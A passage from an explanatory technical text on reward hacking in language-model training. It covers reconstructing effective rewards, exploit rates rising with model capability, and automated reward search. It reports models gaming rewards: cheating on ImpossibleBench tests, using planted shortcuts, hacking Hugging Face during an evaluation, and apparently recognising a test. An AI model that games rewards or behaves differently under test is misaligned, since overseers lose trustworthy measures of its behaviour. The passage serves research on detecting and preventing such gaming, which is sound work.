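The terms describe what the designer wrote, but the policy may have responded mainly to something else that happened to earn reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover that effective reward by comparing the trained model with its starting version. They rely on a known result for training that limits drift from a starting model. For the best possible policy, the reward of response y to prompt x is

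R(x, y) = β log [ π_trained(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ] + a constant for the prompt

where β is the strength of the drift penalty. Responses that training made more likely must have earned more reward. To estimate R, the researchers give a network one response from the trained model and four from the starting model, and train it to pick out the first by giving it the highest score.

A sparse autoencoder then splits that network's internal activity into features, each of which adds to or subtracts from the score. The researchers flag features that contribute far more on known hacks than on ordinary responses. In a model biased towards long responses, they found 22 such features, corresponding to long-winded explanation, restatement, needless caveats and padded lists.

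The reconstruction was tested on five reward models whose scores were known. The reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones, and agreed with them on which of two responses was better 84 to 88 percent of the time. Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46 to 49 percent of comparisons with the original policies, where 50 percent would mean the two were equally good.

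This is good evidence that the method captures how training changed these models, but weaker evidence about why, since many different rewards can produce the same policy, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also assumes that training reached the best policy, and a side effect that never earned reward would look the same as a rewarded behaviour. The diagnosis needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it can miss a kind that nobody has noticed. The tests used learned reward models for general responses. If the reward were based on correct mathematics, a small network might learn the style of correct solutions because it can't check them. A designer should treat a flagged feature as a hypothesis and test it by changing the reward and training again.

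### Retesting with each stronger model

A stronger policy can write responses that the old test set lacks, even though the reward still scores any given response the same way. Suppose a weak policy finds an exploit once in 100,000 attempts. Over 259,200 episodes, the size of the AppWorld run, it would find the exploit two or three times. A stronger policy that finds it once in 100 attempts would do so about 2,600 times, even before training reinforced it.

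Researchers documented abrupt changes of this kind in 2022. At certain capability thresholds, an agent's behaviour shifted and its true reward fell sharply, so results from weaker agents gave little warning. Roth and colleagues cite a more recent case in which models exploited flaws that nobody had known about. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A checker may therefore seem secure only because no earlier policy was able to break it.

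Stronger models don't always cheat more. In the text games, GPT-5.4 used the planted shortcuts in 8.5 percent of trajectories, while the older GPT-5 Codex did so in 23.3 percent. Cheating rates also depend on the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but on at most 2 percent in EvilGenie. A designer therefore can't extrapolate from the previous model or rely on one benchmark. For each new model, the designer should use that model's own gaming responses in the hand-made set and repeat the trial run and exploit search. Planted exploits may also reveal less if the new model recognizes them as a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 appeared to do in the experiment described earlier.

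### Letting a model search for rewards

Automated search uses many trial runs instead of hand tuning. Ahmadi and colleagues had Kimi K2 write ten reward terms in each of five rounds. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each term, ranked the results, and gave Kimi K2 the ranking before it wrote the next ten. The search took about 40 hours on one GPU.

The best single term raised accuracy from 43.8 to 64.9 percent, and the best combination reached 66.0 percent. Most terms helped little or did harm, so the search was useful mainly because it found a few good ones. The average F1 score, which tracks accuracy in this experiment, was 0.596 in the first round and 0.632 in the last, compared with 0.609 for training without any generated term.

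As a control, the researchers combined five randomly chosen terms, and accuracy fell to 2.4 percent. They conclude that feeding the rankings back to Kimi K2 caused the gain. But the random set included the brevity term that had already ruined training on its own, so the control mainly shows that including one bad term is dangerous. A better control would have used fifty terms written without feedback and ranked in the same way.

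The researchers also chose the winners on the same 1,319 test questions they used to report accuracy. If chance moves each result by 1.7 points, the luckiest of 50 equally good terms would look almost four points better than it is, so a search needs separate sets of problems for training, choosing terms and reporting results. Luck of that size can't explain a gain of 21 points, but some of the gain may come from better formatting, because the run without generated terms never got the more lenient scoring. The winning term rewards three lines of reasoning whatever they contain, so it also needs to be tested on a padded wrong answer in the hand-made test set and in a run much longer than 500 steps.
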